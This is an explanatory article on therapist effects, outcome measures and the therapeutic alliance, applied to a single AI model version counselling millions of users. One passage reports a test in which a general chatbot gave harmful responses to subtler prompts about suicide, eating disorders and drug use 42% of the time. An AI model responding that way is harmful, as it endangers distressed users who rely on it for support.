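# What therapist effects research predicts for one AI model counselling millions of people

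## Talking therapy, its outcomes and the move to chatbots

Talking therapy, or psychotherapy, treats psychological problems through structured conversation with a trained person. The best-known kind for depression and anxiety is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which client and therapist look for the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going and practise changing them. Courses are often short. In England's public programme, NHS Talking Therapies, 674,683 referrals ended in a completed course in the year to March 2026, after an average of 8.6 sessions, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026).

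Work on that scale takes thousands of therapists, and some of them get better results than others. The therapist effect is the share of the variation in clients' outcomes that is due to differences between therapists. Researchers have also linked outcomes to the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Both lines of research developed around therapists who each see a limited number of clients. Millions of people now take similar problems to AI chatbots, and a single AI model can hold all of those conversations at once. Research on human therapists can help predict how a population's outcomes change when one counsellor replaces thousands, provided "outcome" is clearly defined.

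### Measuring depression and anxiety

Much of the evidence rests on two short questionnaires that clients fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 (the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire) covers symptoms of depression such as low mood and thoughts of being better off dead. Clients rate how often they have had each one in the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total of 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 clinic patients. Mental health professionals who had not seen the scores then interviewed 580 of them. The 41 patients with major depression averaged 17.1 points, and the 474 with no depressive disorder averaged 3.3. A cut-off of 10 correctly classified 88% of the people with major depression and 88% of those without it.

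That is good for a form that takes a few minutes, but a high score is not a diagnosis. Only 7% of the sample had major depression, so even among patients who scored 15 or more, about half did not have it.

The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven items and a total score from 0 to 21. The University of Washington's scoring guide (2017) sets the cut-offs for mild, moderate and severe anxiety at 5, 10 and 15 points. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, developed it for generalized anxiety disorder, a persistent and wide-ranging worry. Services now use it for many other conditions, some of which it fits poorly. For example, it has no items on the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder or the intrusive memories that follow trauma. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018, updated 2024) therefore recommends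 adding a scale made for the particular disorder.

### Spread and effect size

Two groups of clients can have the same average score but differ in how spread out their scores are, so researchers also measure spread. If four clients score 8, 14, 16 and 22 on the PHQ-9, their mean is 15, and they lie 7, 1, 1 and 7 points away from it. The variance is the average of the squared distances, here 25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 5 points, and is roughly how far a typical client is from the mean. (With a sample, statisticians divide the sum of the squared distances by one less than the number of people, which makes little difference in large groups.) The therapist effect is a fraction of the variance.

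The standard deviation is also used to compare treatments. A standardised effect size is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers combine trials that used different questionnaires. If treated clients score 10 on average at the end, untreated ones score 13, and the standard deviation is 6, the effect size is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 is a large one.

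An effect size depends on which standard deviation is used to calculate it. In the sample that Kroenke and his colleagues studied, the scores of patients with major depression and those with no depressive disorder differed by 13.8 points on average. Dividing that gap by the depressed group's standard deviation of 6.1 gives an effect size of 2.3, while dividing it by the other group's 3.8 gives 3.6. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*, found a similar problem in 395 trials comparing psychotherapy for depression with control groups. Their preferred method, which uses scores at the end of treatment, gave an effect of 0.78, but other accepted methods gave effects from 0.65 to 1.24.

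With a standard deviation of 6, an effect of 0.78 is a little under five points on the PHQ-9. That effect is mostly relative to waiting lists and other weak alternatives. When Harrer and colleagues pooled 48 trials comparing psychotherapy with antidepressants, the same method gave an effect of 0.13, which could not be distinguished from zero. The choice of comparison group, or comparator, can affect a counsellor's measured results more than anything the counsellor does.

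### Who got better and who got worse

Some clients can deteriorate even when the average improves, so services also classify each client. The NHS counts a client as a clinical case if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on the GAD-7. A client who started as a case has recovered if they finish below both thresholds.

However, someone who starts just above the line can cross it by chance. To rule out measurement error, NHS England also sets a minimum size for a reliable change, which is 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. A common formula for this minimum multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − r), where r is the scale's reliability, to get the typical error in one score. It then multiplies by √2, because a change involves two scores, and by 1.96, to cover 95% of chance differences. With the figures from Kroenke and colleagues (a standard deviation of 6.1 among depressed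 patients and a reliability of 0.89), the result is 5.6 points. Scores are whole numbers, so the smallest change above this threshold is 6, the same as the NHS figure.

Reliable improvement is a fall of at least that size on one scale or both, with no reliable rise on either. Reliable deterioration is a rise on one scale or both that is too large to put down to measurement error, with no reliable fall on either. Clients who meet the tests for both recovery and reliable improvement have reliably recovered. Five invented clients show how the rules work.

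| Client | PHQ-9, start to end | GAD-7, start to end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 16 to 7 | 12 to 5 | Reliable recovery |
| Ben | 11 to 9 | 7 to 6 | Recovery, but no reliable improvement |
| Carla | 22 to 14 | 15 to 10 | Reliable improvement, but no recovery |
| Dev | 12 to 19 | 9 to 10 | Reliable deterioration |
| Ewa | 18 to 11 | 8 to 13 | Neither improvement nor deterioration |

Carla's PHQ-9 score improved by four times as many points as Ben's, but only Ben counts towards the recovery rate. Ewa became much less depressed but much more anxious, and is included in neither count.

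In 2025–26, 50.1% of NHS referrals that started as clinical cases and completed a course moved to recovery. The rate depends heavily on the measure used. In NHS England's (2026) monthly figures, 68.5% of referrals that finished in June 2026 showed reliable improvement, while 48.1% of those that had started as clinical cases reliably recovered. These percentages don't measure the effect of treatment, because depression and anxiety come and go, and some of these clients would have improved, or got worse, without therapy.

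Missing scores also made services look better than they were. Services used to measure clients only at the start and end of therapy, so they had no final score for people who left early, and those people had tended to do less well. NHS Talking Therapies now asks clients to fill in the questionnaires at every session, a form of routine outcome monitoring, and so has outcome data on 98.5% of the people who have a course of treatment.

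### Scripted, purpose-built and general chatbots

"AI therapy" covers products that work in different ways. In a scripted chatbot, people write the replies in advance, often as CBT exercises, and software chooses among them based on the user's answers. Woebot was the best-known example. A scripted chatbot cannot give advice that nobody wrote, but it also cannot respond properly to things its writers did not foresee. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) reports that Woebot's makers discontinued it in summer 2025 and named regulation as a main reason.

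Purpose-built generative chatbots, such as Ash from Slingshot and Therabot from researchers at Dartmouth College, write each reply afresh. They run on a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) that the developer has adapted for psychological support. Developers usually define what the chatbot is for and add safeguards. Ash, for instance, has a separate classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk.

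People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and most of the figures on public use concern these. *Chatbot Safety*, by the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, describes a test in which three successive releases of ChatGPT (5, 5.1 and 5.2) all recognised direct questions about suicide as dangerous and pointed to crisis services. Grohol (2026) therefore goes too far in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* by arguing that a general model has no defined scope, safety protocol or clinical oversight at all. But the ChatGPT releases did much worse when the danger was less obvious. On subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful responses 42% of the time and Ash 6%. Slingshot, which sells Ash, ran the test, so someone else needs to confirm the size of the gap. There is less evidence from trials of whether chatbots relieve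 symptoms.

### Why users of a version share one counsellor

A developer builds a general assistant in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer uses an enormous body of text to adjust the billions of numbers inside a neural network, called weights, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting network can continue any document but is not yet much use in conversation. In the second stage, the developer trains it on examples of good replies, then has people or other AI models grade its own replies and adjusts the weights to make highly graded replies more likely. Before release, the developer adds system instructions, a fixed text placed before the user's words, and safeguards such as filters for dangerous content.

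A version is one fixed release of the model with its system instructions and safeguards. Changing any of these makes a new version. The company may run a version on thousands of machines, but every machine holds the same weights. Two users still get different replies because they type different things, the software picks words partly at random, and some assistants keep notes from earlier chats. But the model brings the same tendencies from training to every chat, such as how readily it agrees with a user or how it responds to a hint of self-harm.

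Human therapists also have much in common, including textbooks and treatment manuals, but they learned from different supervisors and have led different lives. A client who makes no progress with one therapist can ask for another, whereas someone who opens a new chat with the same version of the model gets the same counsellor again.

### How many people use chatbots this way

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

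Younger people report similar levels. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed by the research institute RAND said they had asked a chatbot for advice at times when they felt stressed, nervous, angry or sad. About a year before, a comparable survey had put the share at 13.1%. The 19.2% represents roughly 8.2 million people, according to the Washington Times (2026). The question is broad enough to include a teenager who once asked ChatGPT what to do about an argument with a friend.

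Some larger percentages cover more than mental health. *One-third of adults are using AI chatbots to seek health information* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they use chatbots for "physical or mental health advice". That figure includes people who ask only about physical health.

The most quoted figure, 48.7%, comes from a survey of 499 US adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used a language model in the past year. About 243 of them had used one for mental health support. Sentio's *AI and the Future of Therapy Careers*, a guide co-written by the survey's lead author, states that the figure does not apply to everyone with a mental health condition. Others have dropped this qualification, including Grohol, who gives 48.7% as the share of all people with mental health concerns. If half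 of the people with such conditions had used a language model, the share of all of them who had used one for support would be about 24%.

Sentio estimates that roughly 13 million Americans use ChatGPT for mental health support. It bases this on the 59 million adults with a mental illness, the 23% of adults who had used ChatGPT by early 2024, and the 48.7%. Multiplying all three numbers gives about 6.6 million, and multiplying only the first two gives the larger total.

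The Pew figure of one in ten adults is a safer basis for an estimate. Insel cites survey data in which 13.4% of US adults, about 36 million people, were in outpatient therapy, which implies an adult population of nearly 270 million. A tenth of that is 27 million people who at least sometimes take their troubles to a chatbot. They are spread over several companies and many versions, and few of them are having anything like a course of therapy. But if only one in ten relies on the same version, that is still 2.7 million people. At 100 clients a year each, it would take 27,000 human therapists to see that many. Some of those therapists would be excellent and some poor, and their mistakes would differ. The people using one version would all depend on how good that single counsellor is, and it may be better for some of them than for others.

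## How much the individual therapist matters

All users of a model version share one counsellor, and how much that matters depends on how much counsellors differ. If every therapist got the same results, replacing thousands of them with one of similar quality would change very little. Researchers have been trying to measure the differences since the 1970s, and they usually find that about 5% of the variation in clients' outcomes is due to the therapist. That is enough to matter, though showing why takes some arithmetic.

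### Calculating the therapist effect

The statistic for the therapist effect is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between therapists ÷ (variance between therapists + variance among clients of the same therapist)

The denominator is the total variance. Between-therapist variance is how much therapists' average results differ after allowing for the clients they see. The ICC ranges from 0, where it makes no difference which therapist a client gets, to 1, where all of a therapist's clients have the same outcome.

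Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, calculated the therapist effect from the records of 4,034 depressed clients whom 61 therapists in one NHS service saw for two to 20 sessions. Clients of the average therapist improved by 7.8 points on the PHQ-9. The variance was 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 among clients of the same therapist, so the therapist effect (the ICC) was 2.117 ÷ (2.117 + 34.641) = 0.058, or 5.8%.

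Taking the square root of the variance between therapists gives a standard deviation of about 1.45 points. A typical good therapist (one standard deviation above the average) would therefore see a mean improvement of roughly 9.3 points, and a typical weak one (one below) 6.4. Clients of the same therapist vary much more, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so most of the variation in clients' improvement is unrelated to which therapist they see.

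Therapists' averages differ partly by luck, so the variance between those averages overstates the real variance between therapists. If therapists of identical ability saw 12 clients each, their averages would still vary with a standard deviation of 5.9 ÷ √12, or 1.7 points, which is more than the real differences between therapists. Researchers therefore use multilevel models to estimate how much the averages would vary by chance, and count only the variation beyond that.

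Therapists also have different caseloads. One who mainly sees severely depressed people who are out of work will have worse average outcomes than an equally good colleague with easier clients. Saxon and his colleagues adjusted for clients' initial depression and anxiety, employment and ethnicity. Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, studied 6,146 clients of 581 therapists working for an American managed care company. Therapists explained 7.8% of the variance in final scores before adjustment for clients' initial distress, and about 5% after it. The variance between therapists fell by about two-thirds, from 24.5 to 8.5. Their share of the total variance fell less steeply because initial distress also explained nearly half of the variance among clients, so the total shrank too.

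The statistical model cannot adjust for client differences that the services did not record. Some therapists may attract clients whose outlook is poor for unrecorded reasons, and the model will then attribute part of that disadvantage to the therapist's lack of skill. Randomly assigning clients to therapists would solve this problem, but few of these studies did so.

### Estimates since the 1970s

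*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) traces the subject to a 1974 report by Ricks on two therapists who had treated emotionally disturbed adolescents. Four of one therapist's 15 clients developed schizophrenia as adults, against 11 of the other's 13. The adolescents called the first therapist "supershrink". With only two therapists and 28 clients, it is impossible to separate the therapists' skill from luck and differences between their clients.

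In 1991 Crits-Christoph and colleagues pooled 27 treatment groups from 15 studies in *Meta‐Analysis of Therapist Effects in Psychotherapy Outcome Studies*. On average, differences between therapists accounted for 8.6% of the variation in patients' outcomes, though individual estimates ranged from 0% to nearly 50%. Baldwin and Imel's 2013 review of 46 studies found a lower average of 5%, with about 3% in clinical trials and 7% in routine care. Johns and colleagues then reviewed 20 studies from 2012 to 2016 and also found an average of 5%, with a range from 0.2% to 29%.

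These figures are uncertain, partly because the median study in Baldwin and Imel's review had only nine therapists. If the true effect were 5% and a researcher knew the exact ability of each of nine therapists drawn at random, the estimate could still easily fall anywhere between about 1.4% and 10%. Estimates from real studies are even less precise, because researchers must also estimate each therapist's ability from a handful of clients.

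The 29% in the later review, for example, came from a trial in which ten therapists treated pregnant women who used drugs, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out one therapist. Wampold and Brown found a therapist effect of 35% among clients who took psychiatric medication alongside therapy, but they had only 15 therapists for that analysis and rightly call it exploratory.

Small studies also seem to push the published estimates upwards. Across the 20 studies that Johns and colleagues reviewed, those with more therapists tended to find smaller effects (the correlation was −0.67), and the results suggested that small studies with large effects were over-represented. But studies have grown, and the median number of therapists in the newer review was 57.5. Statisticians regard 50 as acceptable and 100 as preferable. The big studies of routine care also produced fairly similar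 estimates, at about 5% for Wampold and Brown's 581 therapists, 5.8% for the 61 in the NHS service and 6.6% for another 119 in Britain. The average is probably near 5% in ordinary outpatient therapy.

Estimates of how much the individual therapist matters may not apply far beyond the settings studied. *Integration and Conclusions* (2021) warns that most of the research covers particular populations, treatments and measures, often using very large databases from university counselling centres or managed care.

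### When the choice of therapist matters most

The most informative single study is *Patterns of therapist variability* (Saxon and Barkham, 2012), which analysed 10,786 clients who had completed counselling or psychological therapy with 119 therapists in NHS primary care. It measured outcomes with the CORE-OM, a 34-item questionnaire about well-being, symptoms, everyday functioning and risk of harm. Each therapist had at least 30 clients. Most clients in the database saw the next available therapist, which is not random assignment but makes it less likely that the best therapists got the easiest clients.

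The 6.6% figure is for a client with problems of average severity. The therapist effect was only 1% or 2% for people with very mild problems and rose to 10% for those with the worst scores. The choice of therapist therefore matters much more for someone in serious distress than for someone who is slightly low. Severe problems generally made a good outcome less likely, but they reduced the chance less than usual for clients of some effective therapists and more than usual for clients of some ineffective ones.

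Therapist effects also tend to be larger in settings that treat more severe problems. Johns and colleagues calculated averages of around 3% in university counselling centres, where students tend to have milder problems, and 5% in primary care. Two small studies of specialist services averaged about 13%, which fits the pattern, but they included very few therapists.

Therapists also differ more in their results when therapy is longer. In the NHS service that Saxon and colleagues studied, the therapist effect was 2% among clients who had two sessions, 5.8% at the average of seven and around 40% at 20. The last figure is uncertain because very few clients had 20 sessions. Therapists also had to agree any extra sessions with a supervisor, and presumably did so for the more difficult cases, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of severity. Still, it makes sense that a therapist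 who sees someone only twice has little opportunity to do much good or harm.

The researchers found a therapist effect of 11.2% among clients who completed therapy, but no significant effect among those who dropped out. Good therapists did only slightly better than weak ones with clients who left early. Their advantage came from losing fewer clients and helping the rest more.

### Is 5% small?

A therapist effect of 5% is small for predicting what will happen to one client. About 95% of the variance lies elsewhere, so one client may well recover with a weak therapist while another does not recover with an excellent one. But whether someone gets therapy at all also explains only a small part of the variance in outcomes. Harrer and colleagues found an effect size of 0.78 for therapy against control groups, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance if half of the people get therapy and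 half don't. Saxon and Barkham use a higher estimate of 20% for therapy's total contribution. On either figure, a therapist effect of 5% is a substantial fraction of what people can gain from therapy.

Among Saxon and Barkham's 119 therapists, the proportion of clients who recovered ranged from 23.5% to 95.6%. This range exaggerates the differences between therapists, because a therapist with 30 clients and a true recovery rate of 60% could easily record anything from about 42% to 78% by chance. Case mix also affects raw recovery rates. Eight of the 19 therapists whom the statistical model identified as below average were not among the 19 with the lowest raw rates.

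A fairer comparison groups therapists by whether their results were statistically distinguishable from the average. For 79 therapists, they were not. Another 21 were better than average, and 77% of their clients recovered. For the 19 who were worse than average, Saxon and Barkham give a recovery rate of 42.4% in one place and client numbers that work out at 46% in another. Either way, the gap between the two groups is more than 30 percentage points. Reliable deterioration was rare in every group, but it was about three times as common with the below-average therapists (1.6%) as with the others.

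The 19 weakest therapists saw 1,704 clinical cases. If those cases had recovered at the average rate for the other therapists' cases, about 265 more would have recovered. When Saxon and Barkham removed the 19 therapists from the data, the overall recovery rate rose from 61.6% to 64.9% and the therapist effect fell from 6.6% to 4.6%, so a fair amount of the variation between therapists came from this small group.

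Saxon and Barkham sorted therapists into groups using the same clients whose recoveries they then counted, so some therapists will have reached the top group partly by luck. Wampold and Brown avoided this problem by ranking therapists on their earlier clients and then looking at how their later clients did. Among the 73 therapists with at least 18 clients in the data, 35% of the top quarter's later clients improved reliably, against 22% of the bottom quarter's. The average improvement was 0.47 standard deviations for the top quarter's later clients and 0.20 for the bottom quarter's.

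The gap is 13 percentage points, narrower than the British one, although the two studies used different questionnaires and definitions of success. It is still large enough to matter to anyone choosing a therapist, and it shows that some therapists consistently get better results than others with different sets of clients. Therapists' age, sex, degree and years of experience explained almost none of the differences, so researchers have turned their attention to interpersonal skill. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* notes that the same therapist's results also vary with the client and the treatment.

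### What happens when therapists follow the same manual

If therapists get different results because they do different things, giving them all the same instructions should make their results more similar. In 1991, Crits-Christoph and colleagues found that differences between therapists were smaller in studies that used a treatment manual, and also in studies with more experienced therapists. Baldwin and Imel's figures of 3% in trials and 7% in routine care also fit this explanation, because trials usually involve manuals, training and close supervision.

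The newer review contradicts them. Johns and colleagues found a larger therapist effect in trials than in routine care. Their estimate for trials was 8% to 17%, depending on how they weighted the studies, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only three trials. They also describe a study outside those trials in which the therapist effect was 21% even though the therapists used a CBT manual for chronic fatigue syndrome, so a manual doesn't guarantee uniform results.

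Comparing trials with routine care is a poor test because, as Wampold and Brown point out, trials recruit clients who resemble one another, often with a single diagnosis and few other problems. This reduces the variance among clients and so raises the ICC, even if the therapists differ no more than usual. A better test would compare a tightly scripted therapy with a looser one in the same trial.

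In *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, Mehta, Constantino and colleagues (2024) compared therapist effects in two treatments from a Dutch trial. The trial randomly assigned adults with major depression to 16 sessions of either CBT or psychodynamic therapy, which explores the relationship patterns behind a person's depression. The CBT manual set out the content of each session, while the psychodynamic manual gave therapists principles to apply as they saw fit. On average the two treatments worked about equally well, but their therapist effects were quite different.

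| Outcome | Therapist effect in CBT | Therapist effect in psychodynamic therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, rated by a clinician | 2% | 16% |
| Depression, rated by the client | 6% | 16% |
| General distress, rated by the client | 4% | 10% |

All three gaps were in the expected direction, but only the one for clinician-rated depression was statistically significant. The analysis covered 254 clients and 59 therapists, or little more than four clients per therapist. The psychodynamic therapists may instead have varied more because they were a more mixed group. All 24 CBT therapists were psychologists, while 23 of the 35 psychodynamic therapists were psychiatrists or training to be. Or psychodynamic therapy may give the individual therapist more influence, however detailed the manual is, because it relies so heavily on the client's relationship with the therapist.

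Mehta and colleagues suggest that a strict manual could improve weaker therapists' results, by giving them a sound plan to follow, and worsen the best therapists' results, by stopping them from adapting to the client. That would explain how the two treatments could have similar averages but such different spreads. This is speculation, as they acknowledge, because the trial cannot show how the same therapists would have done under the other conditions.

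*Heterogeneity of Treatment Outcomes Across Therapists and Sites in a Randomized Multicentre Trial* (Petter, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) analysed outcomes for 255 clients treated by 79 therapists at nine sites in a German trial of two manual-based treatments for chronic depression. Therapists accounted for 1.1% of the variance. With about three clients per therapist, however, the 95% interval ran from 0% to 8.1%, so the result is compatible with no therapist effect and also with one larger than the average for routine care.

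Average outcomes differed little between sites (1.7% of the variance), but the advantage of one treatment over the other seemed to depend on the site. That accounted for 12.5% of the variance, with a very wide interval from 0.1% to 44.4%. If the finding holds up, two clinics can use the same pair of manuals and reach different conclusions about which treatment is better.

### Therapy over the internet

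Internet-delivered therapy is even more standardised. Clients typically work through a fixed online CBT course, while a therapist encourages them and comments on their exercises. *The promise and pitfalls of the internet for cognitive behavioral therapy* (Andersson, 2010) reported that therapist effects in such programmes appeared to be minimal, but the early studies were too small to confirm this. One had ten therapists with about ten clients each. It estimated therapist effects of 7% to 11% for depression, which is similar to face-to-face therapy, but the estimates were not statistically significant.

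Two larger studies from 2026 are more informative. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,145 clients of 44 therapists in routine care. Differences between therapists explained 1.5% of the variance in how anxiety changed over time, 1.4% for depression, and 2.3% for whether clients completed the treatment. All of these effects were statistically significant but well below the usual 5%. Feliciano and colleagues want the results replicated elsewhere before anyone draws firm conclusions.

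Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2026), in *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults*, found even smaller differences between therapists. They used three German trials of the same seven-module course for depression, covering 4,589 clients, with 10 to 40 therapists per trial. Therapists wrote feedback on each module, starting from prepared blocks of text. Differences between therapists explained 0.7%, 0.5% and 0.2% of the variance in symptom change in the three trials.

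Heinrich and colleagues also translate this into points on the PHQ-9. If pairs of therapists were chosen at random and given identical clients, the expected difference in improvement would be less than 0.28 points for half of the pairs in the first trial, and less than 0.12 in the third. The same calculation gives about 1.4 points for the face-to-face therapists in Saxon and colleagues' NHS service. The online therapists were close to interchangeable, at least in their effect on symptoms. But they had all trained on the same course and worked under supervision at one university, so therapists elsewhere might vary more.

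A low estimate of therapist effects can come from the analysis as well as from the treatment, as two studies from outside internet therapy suggest. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* (Ali, Littlewood and colleagues, 2014) studied the brief, structured help that the NHS offers for milder problems. According to Johns and colleagues, it found therapist effects of about 1%, but another team found 6% to 7% in a very similar service with the same questionnaires. The two studies used different statistical models, and the first did not adjust for initial severity.

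### Why the trend is only suggestive for AI

Clients' results tend to depend less on the individual therapist when more of their treatment comes from a common source. The therapist effect falls from 16% in flexible therapy to about 5% in ordinary practice and roughly 1% online. The research partly supports extending this trend to a chatbot, where there are no differences between counsellors to measure because every copy of a version has the same weights and instructions.

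In an internet therapy course, the course provides most of the treatment and the therapist helps. Heinrich and colleagues found that some therapists habitually wrote much longer feedback than others, but their clients' symptoms improved by about the same amount. This suggests that the fixed material produced most of the improvement. A scripted chatbot resembles that material, but a general assistant composes every reply itself, and there is no separate course to make up for a poor reply. Its users all encounter the same tendencies, but these standardise treatment much less than a manual does.

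We also can't tell from a small therapist effect whether the treatment is any good. Johns and colleagues point out that it means only that therapists' results are close to the average, whether that average is high or low. If a thousand therapists were all equally bad, their ICC would be zero. The Dutch trial gives no reason to expect uniformity to improve the average, since the more standardised treatment did about as well as the looser one.

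Finally, the online trials enrolled people for whom the choice of therapist matters least. The three that Heinrich and colleagues analysed recruited volunteers, mostly with mild to moderate depression, and excluded anyone with elevated suicidality or a history of psychosis. Saxon and Barkham found the largest differences between therapists among the most distressed clients. Highly distressed people can open a general assistant at any hour without an assessment, and we can infer very little from the evidence on internet therapy about how they will fare.

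## The alliance between therapist and client

The relationship between therapist and client, known as the alliance, may help explain why some therapists get better results than others. In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Bordin defined the alliance as a bond between the two, agreement on goals and agreement on tasks. A client who is fond of a therapist may still disagree about goals, wanting help with a failing marriage while the therapist concentrates on panic attacks, or about tasks, thinking that keeping a diary of worries is a waste of time.

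Researchers usually measure the alliance by asking the client. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) quotes typical questionnaire items such as "My therapist and I respect each other" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on". The full Working Alliance Inventory, from which most recent studies take their questions, has 36 items that clients rate from 1 to 7. The studies covered in the paper used 39 measures, and even the best-established ones share less than half of their variance, so two researchers studying "the alliance" may be measuring somewhat different things.

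The review pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. Earlier reviews found correlations between 0.21 and 0.29, so the figure is fairly stable. Squaring the correlation (0.278² = 0.077) shows that alliance predicts about 8% of the variance in outcome. This 8% overlaps with the 5% of variance due to differences between therapists, because a client's rating of the alliance depends partly on the therapist and partly on the client.

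### Therapists' averages and individual ratings

Some therapists form better alliances than others on average. Each therapist also has better alliances with some clients than with others. Either difference could produce the overall correlation, and a regression can separate them:

Outcome = a + W × (client's rating − therapist's average rating) + B × (therapist's average rating − average for all therapists) + u + e

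W (for "within") is the difference in outcome for each point by which a client rates the therapist higher than the therapist's other clients do. B (for "between") is the difference in outcome for each point in the therapist's average rating. The average outcome is a, anything else about the therapist is u, and anything else about the client, including chance, is e.

Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation*, appear to have been the first to estimate both terms together. They studied 331 clients of 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Clients rated the alliance before their fourth session and reported their distress at the start and end of therapy on the OQ-45, a questionnaire scored from 0 (least distress) to 180. Adjusted for initial distress, B was −0.33 and W was −0.08, so stronger alliances went with less distress at the end.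 Only B differed significantly from zero, and B and W differed significantly from each other.

Suppose the average rating is 210 and two clients both give their therapists 215. The first client's therapist averages 225. The model predicts a final score about 4 points better than average, since −0.08 × −10 + −0.33 × 15 = −4.15. The second client's therapist averages 195, and the same calculation gives a score about 3 points worse than average. The client whose therapist generally forms better alliances can expect to do better, even though both clients gave the same rating.

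Baldwin and colleagues suggest that some people rate everyone generously and others harshly. A harsh rater with an excellent therapist gives a middling score but benefits as much as the therapist's other clients. This would explain a small W, although the study had only about four clients per therapist and its estimates are rough. The value of B implies that clients finish 5.8 points better if their therapist is one standard deviation above average in alliance. That is probably too high, because the standard deviation of the therapists' results was only about 3.6 points to begin with (the square root of a between-therapist variance of 12.69).

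### Where the findings conflict

In *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested the therapist's contribution indirectly, using 827 effect sizes from 152 studies. They calculated the number of clients per therapist in each study. Alliance ratings reflect only differences between clients when one therapist sees everybody, but also reflect differences between therapists when every client has a different one. If the therapist's contribution matters, this ratio should therefore affect the correlation between alliance and outcome. It did, even when the researchers allowed for who rated the alliance, which questionnaire the raters used and whether the study was a randomised trial.

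Studies that split the ratings directly have produced mixed results. Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2021), in *Therapist-Level Moderation of Within- and Between-Therapist Process–Outcome Associations*, counted eight earlier studies. Therapists' averages and differences among a therapist's own clients both predicted outcome in three studies, only the averages did in three, and only the differences did in two. Their own study of 212 clients and 42 therapists found, as Baldwin and colleagues had, that only therapists' averages predicted outcome.

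In 2009 Marcus and colleagues reanalysed Baldwin and colleagues' sample with a different statistical model and reached a different result, finding that both parts predicted outcome, according to *A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome* (2018). That paper also reports new results from Swedish primary care, where 456 clients saw 50 therapists. Clients who rated the alliance higher than their therapist's other clients did improved more, but therapists' averages had no significant association with outcome.

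The Swedish study gives stronger evidence that the alliance with individual clients (W) matters than that a therapist's average alliance (B) does not. Its therapists barely differed in their results (an ICC of 0.6%), so there was almost no difference for their average alliances to predict. The estimated association with outcome was also about as large for the averages as for individual clients, but much less certain. Differences in how generously clients rate are less likely to explain the finding about individual clients, because therapists' own ratings of each alliance also predicted outcome. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* reports a similar pattern among young people in mental health and addiction treatment.

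### From one session to the next

Many of these studies measured the alliance only once. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) combined 17 datasets covering 5,350 clients who repeatedly rated both the alliance and their symptoms during the first seven sessions. It compared each client's ratings with that client's usual level, which removes the influence of the therapist's average and the client's rating habits.

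When clients rated the alliance higher than usual after a session, their symptoms tended to be milder than usual at the start of the next one. When they arrived with milder symptoms than usual, they also tended to rate the alliance higher at the end of that session. A better alliance and milder symptoms therefore seem to lead to each other. The link from alliance to later symptoms was stronger among clients who had better alliances and milder symptoms overall.

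### A test of interpersonal skill

If some therapists are better at forming alliances, researchers should be able to observe the skill directly. Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009), in *Therapist Effects*, showed eight film clips to 25 therapists at a university counselling centre. In each clip, which lasted about two minutes, actors re-enacted difficult moments from real sessions. One client was angry and insisted the therapist could not help. Another was silent and withdrawn, a third deferred to the therapist about everything, and a fourth was controlling and treated the therapist as unworthy of him. At set points the therapists replied aloud as if the client were in front of them. Two clinicians who did not know whose answers they were hearing rated the recordings for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and hopefulness.

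The researchers then compared these scores with the progress of the therapists' 1,141 clients, who improved by an average of about one OQ-45 point per session. Clients of therapists with higher scores improved faster. The correlation between a therapist's score and their clients' average rate of improvement was 0.47, which means the scores accounted for about 22% of the variance between therapists. Therapists' ratings of their own social skills did not predict their clients' progress. Clients of older therapists also improved faster, but age no longer predicted improvement once the analysis included the skill scores.

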